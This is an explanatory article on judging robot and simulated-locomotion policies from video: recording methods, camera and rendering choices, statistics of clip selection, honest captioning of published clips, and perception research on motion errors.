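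Seyde and colleagues suggest that rapidly changing commands do little damage in simulation because the body acts as a low-pass filter, meaning that its inertia smooths out fast changes in force. This filtering also makes the changes hard to see in a video. On a real robot, they can wear out the hardware and waste energy, and they may be more frequent. Ahn and colleagues write the rate at which a command changes as J × (ds/dt) + J × (dε/dt), where s is the true state of the body, ε is the sensor noise, and J is how strongly the policy responds to its inputs. In a clean simulation the second term is zero, so a policy with a large J can move smoothly there and shake on the robot. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) likewise attributes jitter on real robots to policies that are too sensitive to their inputs. If a policy will run on a real robot, at least one recorded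 rollout should include realistic sensor noise.

### Looking smooth is a separate matter

A video can also look choppy when the policy is fine. In *Smooth Movers* (2007), McDonnell, Newell and O'Sullivan studied how often an animated character's pose has to change for viewers to accept its motion as smooth. The required rate depended on how fast the movement cycle repeated, how fast the character traveled, how complex the motion was and how many characters there were. Slower or less intense movements generally needed less frequent pose changes. The type of character, its clothing, the complexity of the scene and whether the characters moved in step made no difference in these experiments.

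No single frame rate suits every rollout. Twenty frames per second might be enough for a slow-moving Ant but look choppy for a HalfCheetah at full speed. Recording a fast policy and a slow one at the same low frame rate could make the fast one look worse for reasons unrelated to its control.

The finding is about what looks smooth, and a frame rate that looks smooth can still be far too low to show a 62.5 Hz tremor. The display also affects how smooth a motion looks. *The Influence of Variable Frame Timing on First-Person Gaming* (2023) describes perceived smoothness as depending on how visible false edges, blur and judder (uneven, stuttering motion) are. If a clip judders, redrawing the same motion at a higher frame rate usually shows whether the motion itself is jerky, because only judder caused by the display will fade.

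### Camera, floor and surface

Foot sliding is easy to miss when the camera travels with the body, as Gymnasium's default camera does. If the camera moves at speed V, a planted foot crosses the picture backward at V, and a foot sliding forward at speed u crosses it at V − u. Marks on the floor also move backward at V, so a viewer can compare the foot with them. On a blank floor, hardly anyone would notice a foot sliding forward at 0.3 meters per second during a jog at 2.8, because it would cross the picture at 2.5 instead of 2.8. From a fixed camera at 5 millimeters per pixel, the same foot visibly slips 12 pixels during a contact of a fifth of a second.

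A regular floor pattern can cause aliasing of its own. If the marks are 20 centimeters apart, the body runs at 4 meters per second, and the video has 20 frames per second, the floor moves by exactly one mark between frames, so it seems to stand still. Irregular marks or numbers avoid this.

The way the camera follows a character can also affect how natural its movement looks. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin mention in *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models* (2023, first results published in 1997) that their simulated runner looked more natural when the camera moved at a constant speed. When the camera matched each acceleration of the runner's center of mass, the run looked jerky. This was an informal observation, but using the same camera motion for every clip in a comparison is an easy precaution.

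Whether a video shows that a foot is floating depends mostly on camera height. When a camera looks down at an angle θ, a foot at height h covers the same spot in the picture as a foot on the floor that is h/tan θ farther away. From 45 degrees, a foot hovering 2 centimeters up looks like one planted 2 centimeters farther back. From ground level, the gap appears at its full size, 4 pixels in the earlier example. Shadows help when the camera is higher, because a hovering foot is visibly separated from its shadow. Hodgins and colleagues suggest textured ground and shadows as clues to how the feet move.

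A ground-level camera also has trouble showing movement directly toward or away from it. A foot that slides 6 centimeters toward a camera 4 meters away looks only 1.5% larger. For bodies that move in three dimensions, at least a side view and a front view are needed to show both forward and sideways movement. A single view can also make a failed grasp look successful. In one case, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and an object and only seemed to grasp it.

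How the body is drawn also affects what viewers can see. Hodgins and colleagues showed students pairs of four-second clips of a runner and asked whether the two motions were the same. Half the pairs showed a stick figure and half a solid body made of polygons. Separate groups of about 25 students judged changes in torso rotation, arm swing and added wobble. All three groups did better with the solid body, by 0.43, 0.41 and 0.74 on a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is about 73% correct. Gains of that size would take a viewer from 65% correct with the stick figure to roughly 74% to 80% with the solid body.

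Several students were sure they had done better with the stick figure when they had done worse, so viewers' sense of which picture is clearer isn't a good guide. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin also took the tests and got nearly everything right with both figures, because they knew the motions well. A researcher who has watched a policy for weeks may likewise see faults in a crude rendering that readers will miss.

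It doesn't follow that more realism is always better. Hodgins and colleagues warn against generalizing from two figures, and they think that clothing, skin and motion blur may make quick limb movements look smoother. Smooth, evenly colored limbs have a similar drawback, since a plain cylinder looks the same however it turns about its long axis. Markings solve this. Debian's *humanoid.xml*, a copy of a standard MuJoCo humanoid model, gives the floor a checkered texture and puts white crosses on the body. (It also sets the physics step to 0.005 seconds, where Gymnasium's Humanoid uses 0.003, so it's best to read the clocks from the model file.)

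### Making the recording

The most useful habit is to save the motion itself and make the video afterward. Anyone who has the saved states can film the same rollout again from another angle or at another speed, which nobody can do with a finished video. For Walker2d, the steps are:

1. Save the full state and the command at every physics step. The 17 numbers that the policy receives aren't enough, because they leave out the figure's horizontal position, and without it nobody can check for foot sliding. The full state has 18 numbers. With six commands, an eight-second rollout comes to 96,000 numbers, less than a megabyte.
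2. Note whether the policy used its average command or a random sample around it. Ahn and colleagues measure smoothness on the average command, so that the randomness used for exploration doesn't count as jitter. A clip with sampled commands may show a tremor that the final controller won't have.
3. Restore each saved state and draw it. Running the commands through the simulator again is riskier, because a tiny difference at one footfall can grow into a different gait.
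4. Draw one or two seconds at the physics rate, 500 pictures per second, and play them at 30. One second of motion then lasts about 17 seconds. Drawing pictures any faster adds nothing, since the engine computes no states in between.
5. Film that stretch with a fixed camera at ground level, a second one from the front if the body moves in three dimensions, and a close-up of the feet. Keep a normal-speed clip of the whole rollout as well, because slow motion makes it hard to judge weight and timing.
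6. Draw the contact points, the contact forces as arrows, and the commands as colors on the joints.

In Gymnasium, one call to the environment runs all four physics steps and returns only the last state. To capture every state, the researcher can set frame_skip to 1 in version 5 of the environment and send each command four times. The time limit counts calls, so it must rise from 1,000 to 4,000, or the rollout will end after two seconds. The return from this run will be wrong because the figure collects the staying-up bonus four times as often. The score should therefore come from a normal run.

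Coloring the joints is the best way to catch the 62.5 Hz tremor, because the colors show the command before the body's inertia smooths it. At this playback speed, a joint whose command flips at every control step changes color and changes back almost four times a second, which is easy to see even though the leg barely moves.

Contact arrows do the same for feet. A foot that looks planted but has no arrow is floating, and a foot that moves along the floor with an arrow under it is sliding. A very long arrow marks a hard landing that may look gentle on screen. The arrows need checking too. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, users reported contact forces that were always zero with version 3 or earlier of the Ant and some releases of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. Older versions of the Ant also took its reported position from a value that lags one physics step behind,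 so an overlay based on that value can trail the body by 4 centimeters at 4 meters per second. Recomputing all positions and contacts from the saved state before drawing each picture avoids the lag. A body standing still is a good test of the forces. The Ant weighs 911 grams, so the upward arrows under its feet should add up to about 8.9 newtons.

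## Choosing which rollouts to watch and to publish

Even a good recording shows only one rollout. If a policy falls in five of its 100 evaluation rollouts, a viewer sees a fall only by opening one of those five recordings. Readers of a paper can open only the clips that the researchers published. In both cases, the conclusions people can draw from the clips depend on how many there are and how they were chosen.

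### What a few clean clips can rule out

If a fault appears in a fraction p of a policy's rollouts, the chance that n randomly chosen rollouts all lack it is (1 − p)^n. For example, if one rollout in five contains a fall, three randomly chosen rollouts will show no fall about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate. After n clean clips, find the value of p that would have given a clean run only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

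p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate above which the viewer would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one bad clip.

| Clean clips watched | Chance that all are clean if 20% of rollouts are faulty | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 5.8% |

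After three clean clips, the policy could still fail in more than half its rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives 3/n as a shortcut for the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean clips. The shortcut is close enough from about ten clips on, but for three clips it gives 100%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 clean clips, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At eight seconds each, 299 Walker2d clips take 40 minutes to watch, which is tedious but possible. Testing a real robot that many times is harder because each rollout takes staff time. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem of judging a policy from a small number of runs.

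A single bad clip changes the bound a lot. With one fault in 30 clips, it rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

The formula assumes that the viewer catches every fault. If the viewer notices only half of them, the bound doubles, so ten clean clips are consistent with a failure rate as high as 52%. The formula also assumes that the rollouts are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or one continuous session. In simulation, a policy without randomness that starts from nearly the same pose each time may produce nearly the same rollout 30 times, in which case watching all 30 is roughly equivalent to watching one.

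The bound also applies only to the conditions in the clips. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganized, the policy failed in all eight additional runs from the same arrangements.

A poor policy can also easily produce a good clip. If a policy succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For a policy that succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance is 40% in ten tries and 90% in 45.

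A clip chosen because of how it turned out gives very little information about a policy's reliability. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a policy succeeds 90% of the time or 20%. A success in a randomly chosen clip favors the 90% rate by 4.5 to 1. If the clip is the best of ten, a success favors it by only 1.12 to 1, because a policy with a 20% success rate would succeed at least once in ten rollouts 89% of the time.

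### Ways of picking the clips

By default, Gymnasium's RecordVideo tool follows a fixed schedule. It records episodes whose numbers are perfect cubes: 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 and 729. From episode 1,000 on, it records every thousandth episode. The Farama Foundation's description of the function also lists episode 4, which isn't a cube, but the code skips it. A training run of 10,000 episodes therefore produces 19 clips, ten of them from the first 1,000 episodes.

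This schedule suits someone who wants to watch learning happen, since movement often changes fastest early on. It also prevents anyone from picking the clips after seeing them. But each clip shows a different version of the policy, so 19 clips without a failure don't put a bound on the final policy's failure rate. The last clip can also be up to 999 episodes out of date.

Schedules that count steps can also miss the same parts of every rollout. An example in Isaac Lab records 200 steps out of every 1,500. If every rollout lasts exactly 1,000 steps, these clips start alternately at the beginning and at the midpoint of a rollout. The viewer never sees steps 200 to 499 or 700 to 999, however long training goes on. An interval such as 1,537 steps avoids this because the clips start at many different points in the rollout.

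**Random draws.** The simplest way to choose clips for judging a finished policy is to run many evaluation rollouts and pick some at random. The researcher should pick them before looking at any returns. The 95% bound applies to clips chosen this way.

Watching the rollouts with the lowest returns finds falls faster than watching random ones. The Farama Foundation's evaluation script makes this easy because it saves each episode as a numbered video and logs its return and length. Suppose a policy falls in 3% of its rollouts. Five random clips have a 14% chance of including a fall. But a batch of 100 rollouts has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and since a fall usually cuts the return sharply, it will probably be among the five lowest.

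Watching the rollouts with the lowest returns is a poor way to find faults that the reward doesn't penalize. Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist had a higher reward than the corrected version, and simulator exploits raise the return by definition, so it makes sense to watch a few of the rollouts with the highest returns too. A researcher can't estimate a failure rate from either group, because these rollouts were chosen for their unusual returns.

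**One clip per training seed.** Thirty clean clips from one trained policy are almost no evidence of what the same algorithm would produce with another seed. The case for sampling seeds comes from Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of the random-search paper discussed earlier. They first tested their method on three seeds, as was common, and it matched or beat its competitors on most tasks. They found its low success rate on Walker2d only when they later ran 100 seeds, though it succeeded about 70% of the time on the other MuJoCo bodies.

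The humanoid's peculiar gaits came from the seeds that trained slowly. Mania and colleagues conclude that researchers should run many seeds to see how often training gets stuck in such gaits. One clip from each seed would show this quickly, but a small number of seeds again gives only a rough estimate. If all five of five seeds produce a decent walk, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad seeds is still 45%.

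These methods combine well when the researcher has saved the states of every rollout. A reasonable order is to watch ten random rollouts from each seed's final policy, then the rollouts with the five lowest and five highest returns. Only the random rollouts count toward the failure rate.

### Letting a program choose

A long rollout can contain minutes of steady walking and one stumble. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that picks out the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. It uses Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is

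I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. A car that is about to reach its highway exit is in an important state, because missing the exit means a long detour. A car choosing between two equally quick streets is not.

In the experiments, the program watched 50 simulated games and computed I(s) at every step. It kept the five most important moments, replacing the least important one whenever it found a more important one. Each became a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important moment, with a gap of at least 50 states between clips. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one in the summary and can replace only that one, so the summary doesn't fill up with near-copies.

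Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents trained on a Pac-Man game for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people recruited online watched pairs of summaries with the scores hidden and chose which agent should play for them, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, some showed random stretches of play, and others showed the agent's first stretches of play.

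The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Random clips therefore seem to have improved the odds about fivefold over opening clips (12 / 2.4), so most of the benefit came from not showing the beginning. Opening clips were especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the least and most trained agents. Amir and Amir think this was because the best agent took more risks early in the game. The start of a walking rollout may also be unrepresentative, since the body is still getting up to speed.

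In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips, with odds about three times as high. For HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the odds were about five times as high. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat the basic version on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Viewers who explained their choices there often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Viewers lose this kind of clue when a published video leaves out failures.

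People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips when comparing the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents, but they felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it was enough because they don't know what it left out.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that HIGHLIGHTS has helped people understand what agents can do and form a mental model of their behavior. The paper itself compares two agents, using summaries built from moments when their policies disagree. A researcher can easily do something similar with simulated bodies by restoring one saved state, such as the moment after a push, letting each policy continue from there, and showing the two clips side by side.

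HIGHLIGHTS would need changes before it could summarize walking. Pac-Man has at most four moves, and Amir and Amir warn that their formula may not make sense where there are many possible actions, because a competent agent would never consider the worst one. A Walker2d policy sets six torques, each from a continuous range. At almost any moment, some combination of torques would make the walker fall, so nearly every state could look important. PPO also doesn't learn the Q-values that the formula needs, so someone would have to estimate them separately.

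Choosing clips by the agent's own Q-values can also mislead, because a poorly trained agent may not recognize which moments are dangerous, so its summary could omit them. A summary also doesn't show how often each event happens, which Amir and Amir say later versions should convey. Until then, a summary is good for finding events worth looking at, and random clips are better for judging how common they are.

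### What published clips leave out

Published videos add further selection, some of it unintentional. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements of the shirt. The policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall, but both succeeded on every run from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. A team that happened to film only runs that started from one of those three arrangements would show only successes, even if it published every clip.

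**Speed.** In another of their tests, a robot arm pushed a bowl across a table. One successful run took four seconds. Another took 15 seconds because the arm waved back and forth above the bowl before touching it. At four times normal speed, the slow run would last about as long as the quick one, and the hesitation would look like brisk movement.

Cuts can make a robot look more reliable than it is. If a robot succeeds at each step of a five-step task 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete 17% of uncut runs (0.7⁵). An editor who has five attempts at each step and can join them freely has a 99% chance of assembling a complete success. The edited video may contain nothing false, but the robot would usually fail to complete the sequence it shows.

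Results tables, like videos, can show only the best seed. The Walker2d return of 11,389 in the random-search papers is the highest average return from any of the settings and three seeds that Mania and colleagues tried, as they state in the caption. A video of that policy without such a caption would suggest that the method normally performs this way.

**Remote operation.** A video of a robot controlled remotely by a person may look the same as one of the robot acting alone. This is a particular risk in manipulation research, where labs often train policies on recordings of people operating the robots and may have thousands of these runs with the same robot at the same table. Such a clip shows that the machine can make the movement, but it isn't evidence of what the policy can do. According to New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025), people behind the scenes still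 control much of what Tesla's Optimus robot does. Remotely operated robots can also fail. PC Gamer's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot is in fact not* mentions a remotely operated Neo, a household robot from 1X Technologies, that tried to close a dishwasher and failed.

### The XPeng IRON episode

On November 5, 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng introduced its humanoid robot IRON in Guangzhou by having it walk down a stage like a fashion model. *Too Human to Be a Robot* (Zhu, 2025), a Shanghai news report, describes what followed. IRON moved so well that many people online insisted it was a woman in disguise, and the question became a top topic on the social network Weibo. The next morning XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's internal parts. That evening the company switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering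 of its leg to show the machinery.

*China's robots—from 'factory brains' to vacuums that can pick up your socks* (Gordon, 2025), in *Fortune*, also reports the rumors and the cutting. The suspicion had some basis. When Tesla announced Optimus in 2021, the "robot" on stage was a man in a bodysuit, according to New Mobility News. Even after the leg was cut, some skeptics suggested that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg, according to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike*.

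The viewers inferred what was producing IRON's movement from how natural it looked. They had reason to find the walk lifelike, but their conclusion was wrong. Footage alone may become less and less able to settle such questions. *I-Robot*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says that ordinary clothing is often enough to make a humanoid robot look like a person. It trains a classifier to tell the two apart from their movement, using data from 38 humanoid models.

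Cutting open IRON's leg was good evidence that there was no person inside, but it couldn't show whether someone was steering the robot from offstage, how many rehearsals had failed, or how it would walk on uneven ground. Those are the questions that matter for judging a policy, and XPeng would have needed records to answer them.

The count was missing again soon afterward, when IRON lost its balance and fell on its face during a show at a Shenzhen shopping mall on January 31, 2026. Ngo (2026), in *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut*, reports that it had walked several times without incident earlier that day. XPeng responded that IRON had walked normally multiple times and "only fell over once", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*.

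How reassuring this is depends on how many good walks "multiple" means. With four good walks and one fall, the 95% upper bound on the fall rate is about 66%. With 20 good walks and one fall, it is about 21%. Videos of the fall spread widely while the good walks got much less attention, so people who saw only the popular clip also had a sample selected by outcome, in this case for failure.

According to TechNode's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON falls at debut* (2026), an XPeng vice president said the fall had eased the suspicion that a human performer was operating the robot.

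### How often papers report failures

No one appears to have audited how often papers on learned movement publish their failures. The nearest evidence comes from neighboring fields. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers about robot hands, 89 of which report an experiment on a real robot. Of those 89, 19 omit the number of trials.

A success rate is of little use to a reader without the number of runs. A rate of 90% could mean nine successes in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, or 90 in 100, which raises that lower limit to about 84%. Some of the surveyed papers don't define success because they report other measures, such as how far the hand rotated an object before dropping it. Forty papers report how many unseen objects they tested, and half of those used ten or fewer.

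*Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) counted how many papers on AI systems for people with disabilities gave examples of failure. It found that 78% gave none, even though 74% reported some measure of performance. So at least 52% of the papers reported performance without giving an example of failure. Locomotion papers may do better or worse, since a fall is easy to film and some groups enjoy showing them. But researchers who report a success rate don't necessarily show what the failures look like.

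### What the evaluation guides ask for

Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote the most complete guide. They ask researchers to define success before testing, because people can judge the same rollout differently. Three members of their team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success.

They also recommend that the person judging the runs not know which policy is running and not be the person who provided the training demonstrations. The policies being compared should take turns within one session, starting from matching positions. The report should give the number of runs under each condition, when they took place, and how the starting positions relate to those in training.

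Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask for a description of the common and surprising failures, how often each occurred, and images or videos. In one of their examples, two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, which is no real difference, but they failed differently. Six of the first policy's seven failures involved failing to grasp the bar or dropping it too early. The second policy picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An engineer could have seen what to fix in each policy from a clip of one of its failures, whereas clips of the successes would have looked much alike.

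They also want researchers to release the data from evaluation runs, which they say is uncommon. This would let readers choose their own clips.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, 2025) is the most thorough example of this approach. Several members of the team also wrote the guide, so the paper isn't evidence that others have adopted it. The team tested policies that control two robot arms, running each policy 50 times per real task and usually 200 times per simulated task, for a total of 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated rollouts. On the real robots, an operator matched each starting scene to a reference image laid over the camera view, then ran every policy from that scene in random order without knowing which policy was running.

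The operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases and with the individual answers in 6.3%. So even with written criteria, people occasionally disagree about what happened in a run.

Barreiros and colleagues also published results that a highlight video would omit. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, their fine-tuned version of a pretrained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of rollouts, well below the rate for a policy trained on that task alone. In 89 of the 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting pose. Without a count of all rollouts, this failure would be very easy to leave out, because clips of a motionless robot are dull. They also disclosed that a coding error had scaled some of the training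 data incorrectly. Repeating all the robot tests would have been too expensive, so they checked the error's effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. The released dataset includes the raw evaluation results behind the paper's main comparisons.

Barreiros and colleagues label the videos on their project page as autonomous and playing at normal speed, which takes one line of text. They also warn there that "many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise". They calculate that with 50 rollouts, the 95% interval around a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Few labs can run a robot 1,800 times, but researchers who work in simulation have much less excuse for small samples, since an extra 200 rollouts of Walker2d take very little compute.

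### When a best clip is fair, and what to disclose

The best clip is the right one to show when the claim is only that a robot can do something, because one example is enough to support that claim, even if it was handpicked. If a simulated figure lands a double backflip once in 40 attempts, a clip of that landing shows other researchers that the body, the motors and the training method make it possible. A random clip would probably show a crash. Early work on a hard movement often succeeds this rarely, and a rule against best clips would make it harder to share.

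The label on a best clip must limit what the clip is said to show, because viewers tend to judge from what they saw. "Best of 40 attempts, 1 success" is much better than "best attempt", since readers can also infer from the count that a success rate of 20% is very unlikely. A best clip from simulation shows only what is possible in that physics engine, so it needs a check for exploits even more than an ordinary clip does. The clip must also show a whole attempt, performed by the policy in a single take.

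For any published clip, authors can state the following in a caption or on the project page:

- how many seeds they trained, and which seed and checkpoint the clip shows
- how they picked the clip: at random before watching, by return, or as the best they had
- how many rollouts they ran, how many succeeded, and what counted as success
- the starting positions, and whether training included similar ones
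- the playback speed and every cut
- whether the policy acted alone, and any help from an operator, a harness or a person standing by
- each common type of failure, with a count and at least one clip
- where to find the other rollouts, preferably as saved states

Most of this fits in a two-line caption, such as this one for a walking policy: "This clip was drawn at random from 100 rollouts of seed 4 of 10 at the final checkpoint, and is shown uncut, in real time, with no operator. The policy reached the end without falling in 93 rollouts, and all seven falls are on the project page."

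## Which errors people notice in a moving figure

The failure-rate bounds for clean clips hold only if the viewer catches every fault. How reliably viewers do this depends on the fault. The best evidence comes from psychology and computer animation, where researchers change a recorded movement by a known amount and ask people whether they notice.

### What people read from moving dots

In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached light bulbs or reflective tape to people's main joints and filmed them in the dark. Viewers who saw only 10 to 12 moving dots readily recognized a person walking, running or dancing. Psychologists call this kind of movement biological motion. *Biological and Body Motion Perception*, Giese's review of the research that followed, reports that viewers needed as little as 200 milliseconds of movement but could not easily interpret a still picture of the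 same dots.

People can also use the dots to judge a walker's sex, age and emotional state, recognize a friend, and estimate the weight of a lifted object. Some of these judgments take longer. According to Hodgins and colleagues, viewers in an early experiment needed 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, or about two step cycles, to judge a walker's sex. A rollout clip that shows only a step or two is probably too short for fine judgments.

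It is less clear how much of this information comes from the movement. In *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification*, Bobbert, Lemmens and Groeneveld (2023) showed 209 people still pictures of dots representing six men and six women, seen from the front. They concluded that motion adds fairly little to what the arrangement of the dots reveals about a person's sex. Someone who thinks a rollout looks unnatural may likewise be reacting to the figure's posture or proportions.

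Viewers probably recognize body movement by comparing it with learned patterns. Turning a figure made of dots upside down makes its movement much harder to recognize, which Giese takes as evidence for learned templates and against a general ability to reconstruct a three-dimensional body. In one experiment, viewers didn't notice that the researchers had badly degraded the depth information. *Further Explorations of the Facing Bias in Biological Motion Perception* describes a related effect in which people see a dot figure facing them in about 70–80% of cases when a flat projection doesn't show whether it faces toward or away from them. If people fill in depth this readily, they could easily miss a foot that is out of place along the line of sight.

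Human hands slow down in tight curves, and the relation between speed and curvature roughly follows a power law. Giese reports that people see a dot as moving more smoothly when it follows this law. If a policy swings a hand around a bend at constant speed, the motion could therefore look less smooth than a person's, even if the motor commands never change abruptly.

### Thresholds and sensitivity

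A detection threshold is the size at which viewers notice an error at a fixed rate, such as half the time. Animators like thresholds because they can compare them directly with the errors in a clip. But a threshold also depends on how readily viewers call something wrong, so someone who suspects every clip will seem better at spotting errors than they are.

The sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") corrects for this. It needs two numbers: the hit rate H, which is the share of faulty clips that the viewer calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound clips that the viewer calls faulty. Then

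d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A viewer who is guessing has equal rates and a d′ of 0.

Suppose two people each watch 100 clips in which a foot slides and 100 in which it doesn't. A cautious viewer flags 80 of the sliding clips and 20 of the others, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A suspicious viewer flags 95 and 50, which gives 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. The suspicious viewer catches nearly every slide but is no better at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

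In the stick-figure experiments described earlier, Hodgins and colleagues used a measure similar to d′ that replaces z(p) with half the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p))/2. On that scale, the cautious viewer scores 1.39 and the suspicious one 1.47.

### Errors in the air

Jumps are convenient for these experiments because the correct path of the body's center of mass is known exactly. After takeoff, it depends only on takeoff velocity and gravity. Reitsma and Pollard added errors to human jumps and measured how well people detected them (*Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, 2003). Participants detected errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Reitsma and Pollard used the results to propose an error measure for jumps that reflects what people notice.

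People also seem to have a fairly accurate sense of gravity when they watch a person jump. A body that spends time t in the air rises for half of it, so the height of the jump is

h = ½g(t/2)² = gt²/8

If an animator doubles the height, the time in the air has to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, to keep gravity the same.

Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, tested whether a jump looks more natural when its height and duration fit gravity. They drew recordings of five jumpers as white dots and multiplied the height and duration separately by nine factors from 0.5 to 2, giving 81 combinations. Thirty-two people rated how natural the speed of each jump looked. Ratings tended to be high along the line where height and duration fit Earth's gravity, even when the jump was higher or longer than the recorded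 one. The farther a combination was from that line, the lower its average rating tended to be (correlation −0.90).

Doubling a jump's height and halving its duration makes gravity about eight times too strong, and the reverse makes it about eight times too weak. Of these two most extreme errors, viewers rated the fast, high jump as less natural. Yokosaka and colleagues could explain this by assuming that viewers predict the jump from its initial speed and then react to the difference in velocity. The experiment can't distinguish this from an equally good explanation, that viewers notice only when the jump ends too early or too late.

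Viewers are less strict with objects. A ball that bounces with gravity at about 60% of normal still looks natural to most people, according to *Escape from the Uncanny Valley* (2025), an article by NTT, whose laboratory ran the jumping study.

Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, compared three types of character in one study by giving them the same flights. Changing the type or size of the error affected viewers in much the same way for all three, but people were more sensitive to some errors on the more human-like characters. These included errors in gravity, according to a later summary by Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues (2014) in *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*. Reitsma and colleagues suspected that seeing the character prepare for the jump helps viewers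 notice errors, but they found no evidence that viewers were reacting to a mismatch between the preparation and the flight.

Viewers almost entirely miss some impossible motions. Vicovaro and colleagues also mention a 2007 study of acrobatic jumps that found people were insensitive to even large changes in angular momentum. A body in the air has nothing to push against, so it can't change its angular momentum or its horizontal speed. Viewers seem much better at noticing changes in horizontal speed.

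### Errors in throws

Vicovaro and colleagues measured thresholds for noticing errors in their main experiments. They recorded a man throwing a tennis ball five meters, overarm and underarm, and put the movement on a realistic virtual character. Then they changed the ball's release speed but not its direction. Fifteen people watched from the side and said after each clip whether the ball's path was correct for the throwing movement.

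The clips followed a staircase method. The change in speed grew until the viewer rejected a clip, then shrank until the viewer accepted one, and so on until the direction had reversed eight times. Other sequences started with an obvious error and made it smaller. The researchers shuffled all the sequences together so viewers couldn't guess what was coming.

Another 15 people judged throws in which the character's arm also sped up or slowed down to match the ball. In a further experiment, a ramp replaced the thrower and released the ball at the same position and velocity. The table gives the change in speed that viewers accepted half the time.

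| | Overarm, slower | Overarm, faster | Underarm, slower | Underarm, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human thrower, only the ball changed | 25.8% | 47.9% | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| Human thrower, arm changed to match | 35.6% | 40.6% | 21.4% | 43.9% |
| Ramp, only the ball changed | 34.7% | 24.8% | 38.8% | 14.2% |

Viewers accepted an underarm throw half the time when the ball left the hand 48% too fast, which gave it more than twice the correct kinetic energy and made it land more than twice as far away. They were just as likely to reject an underarm throw that was only 14% too slow, which shortened its flight by about a quarter. When the ball seemed to come off a ramp instead, the pattern reversed and viewers were more sensitive to excess speed, although the ball's original flight was the same. How easily viewers notice an error therefore depends on both its size and what seems to have set the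 ball moving.

Matching the arm to the ball made no statistically significant difference, which agrees with what Reitsma and colleagues found for jumps. Perhaps viewers don't check the movement against its result very closely. Vicovaro and colleagues suggest instead that the altered arm movement may have looked worse, canceling out any benefit from removing the mismatch.

In these results, viewers also did not consistently find too much speed worse than too little. Added acceleration was easier to see in jumps, and fast jumps looked worse than slow ones. But when a human character threw a ball, viewers were more tolerant when the ball was too fast than when it was too slow.

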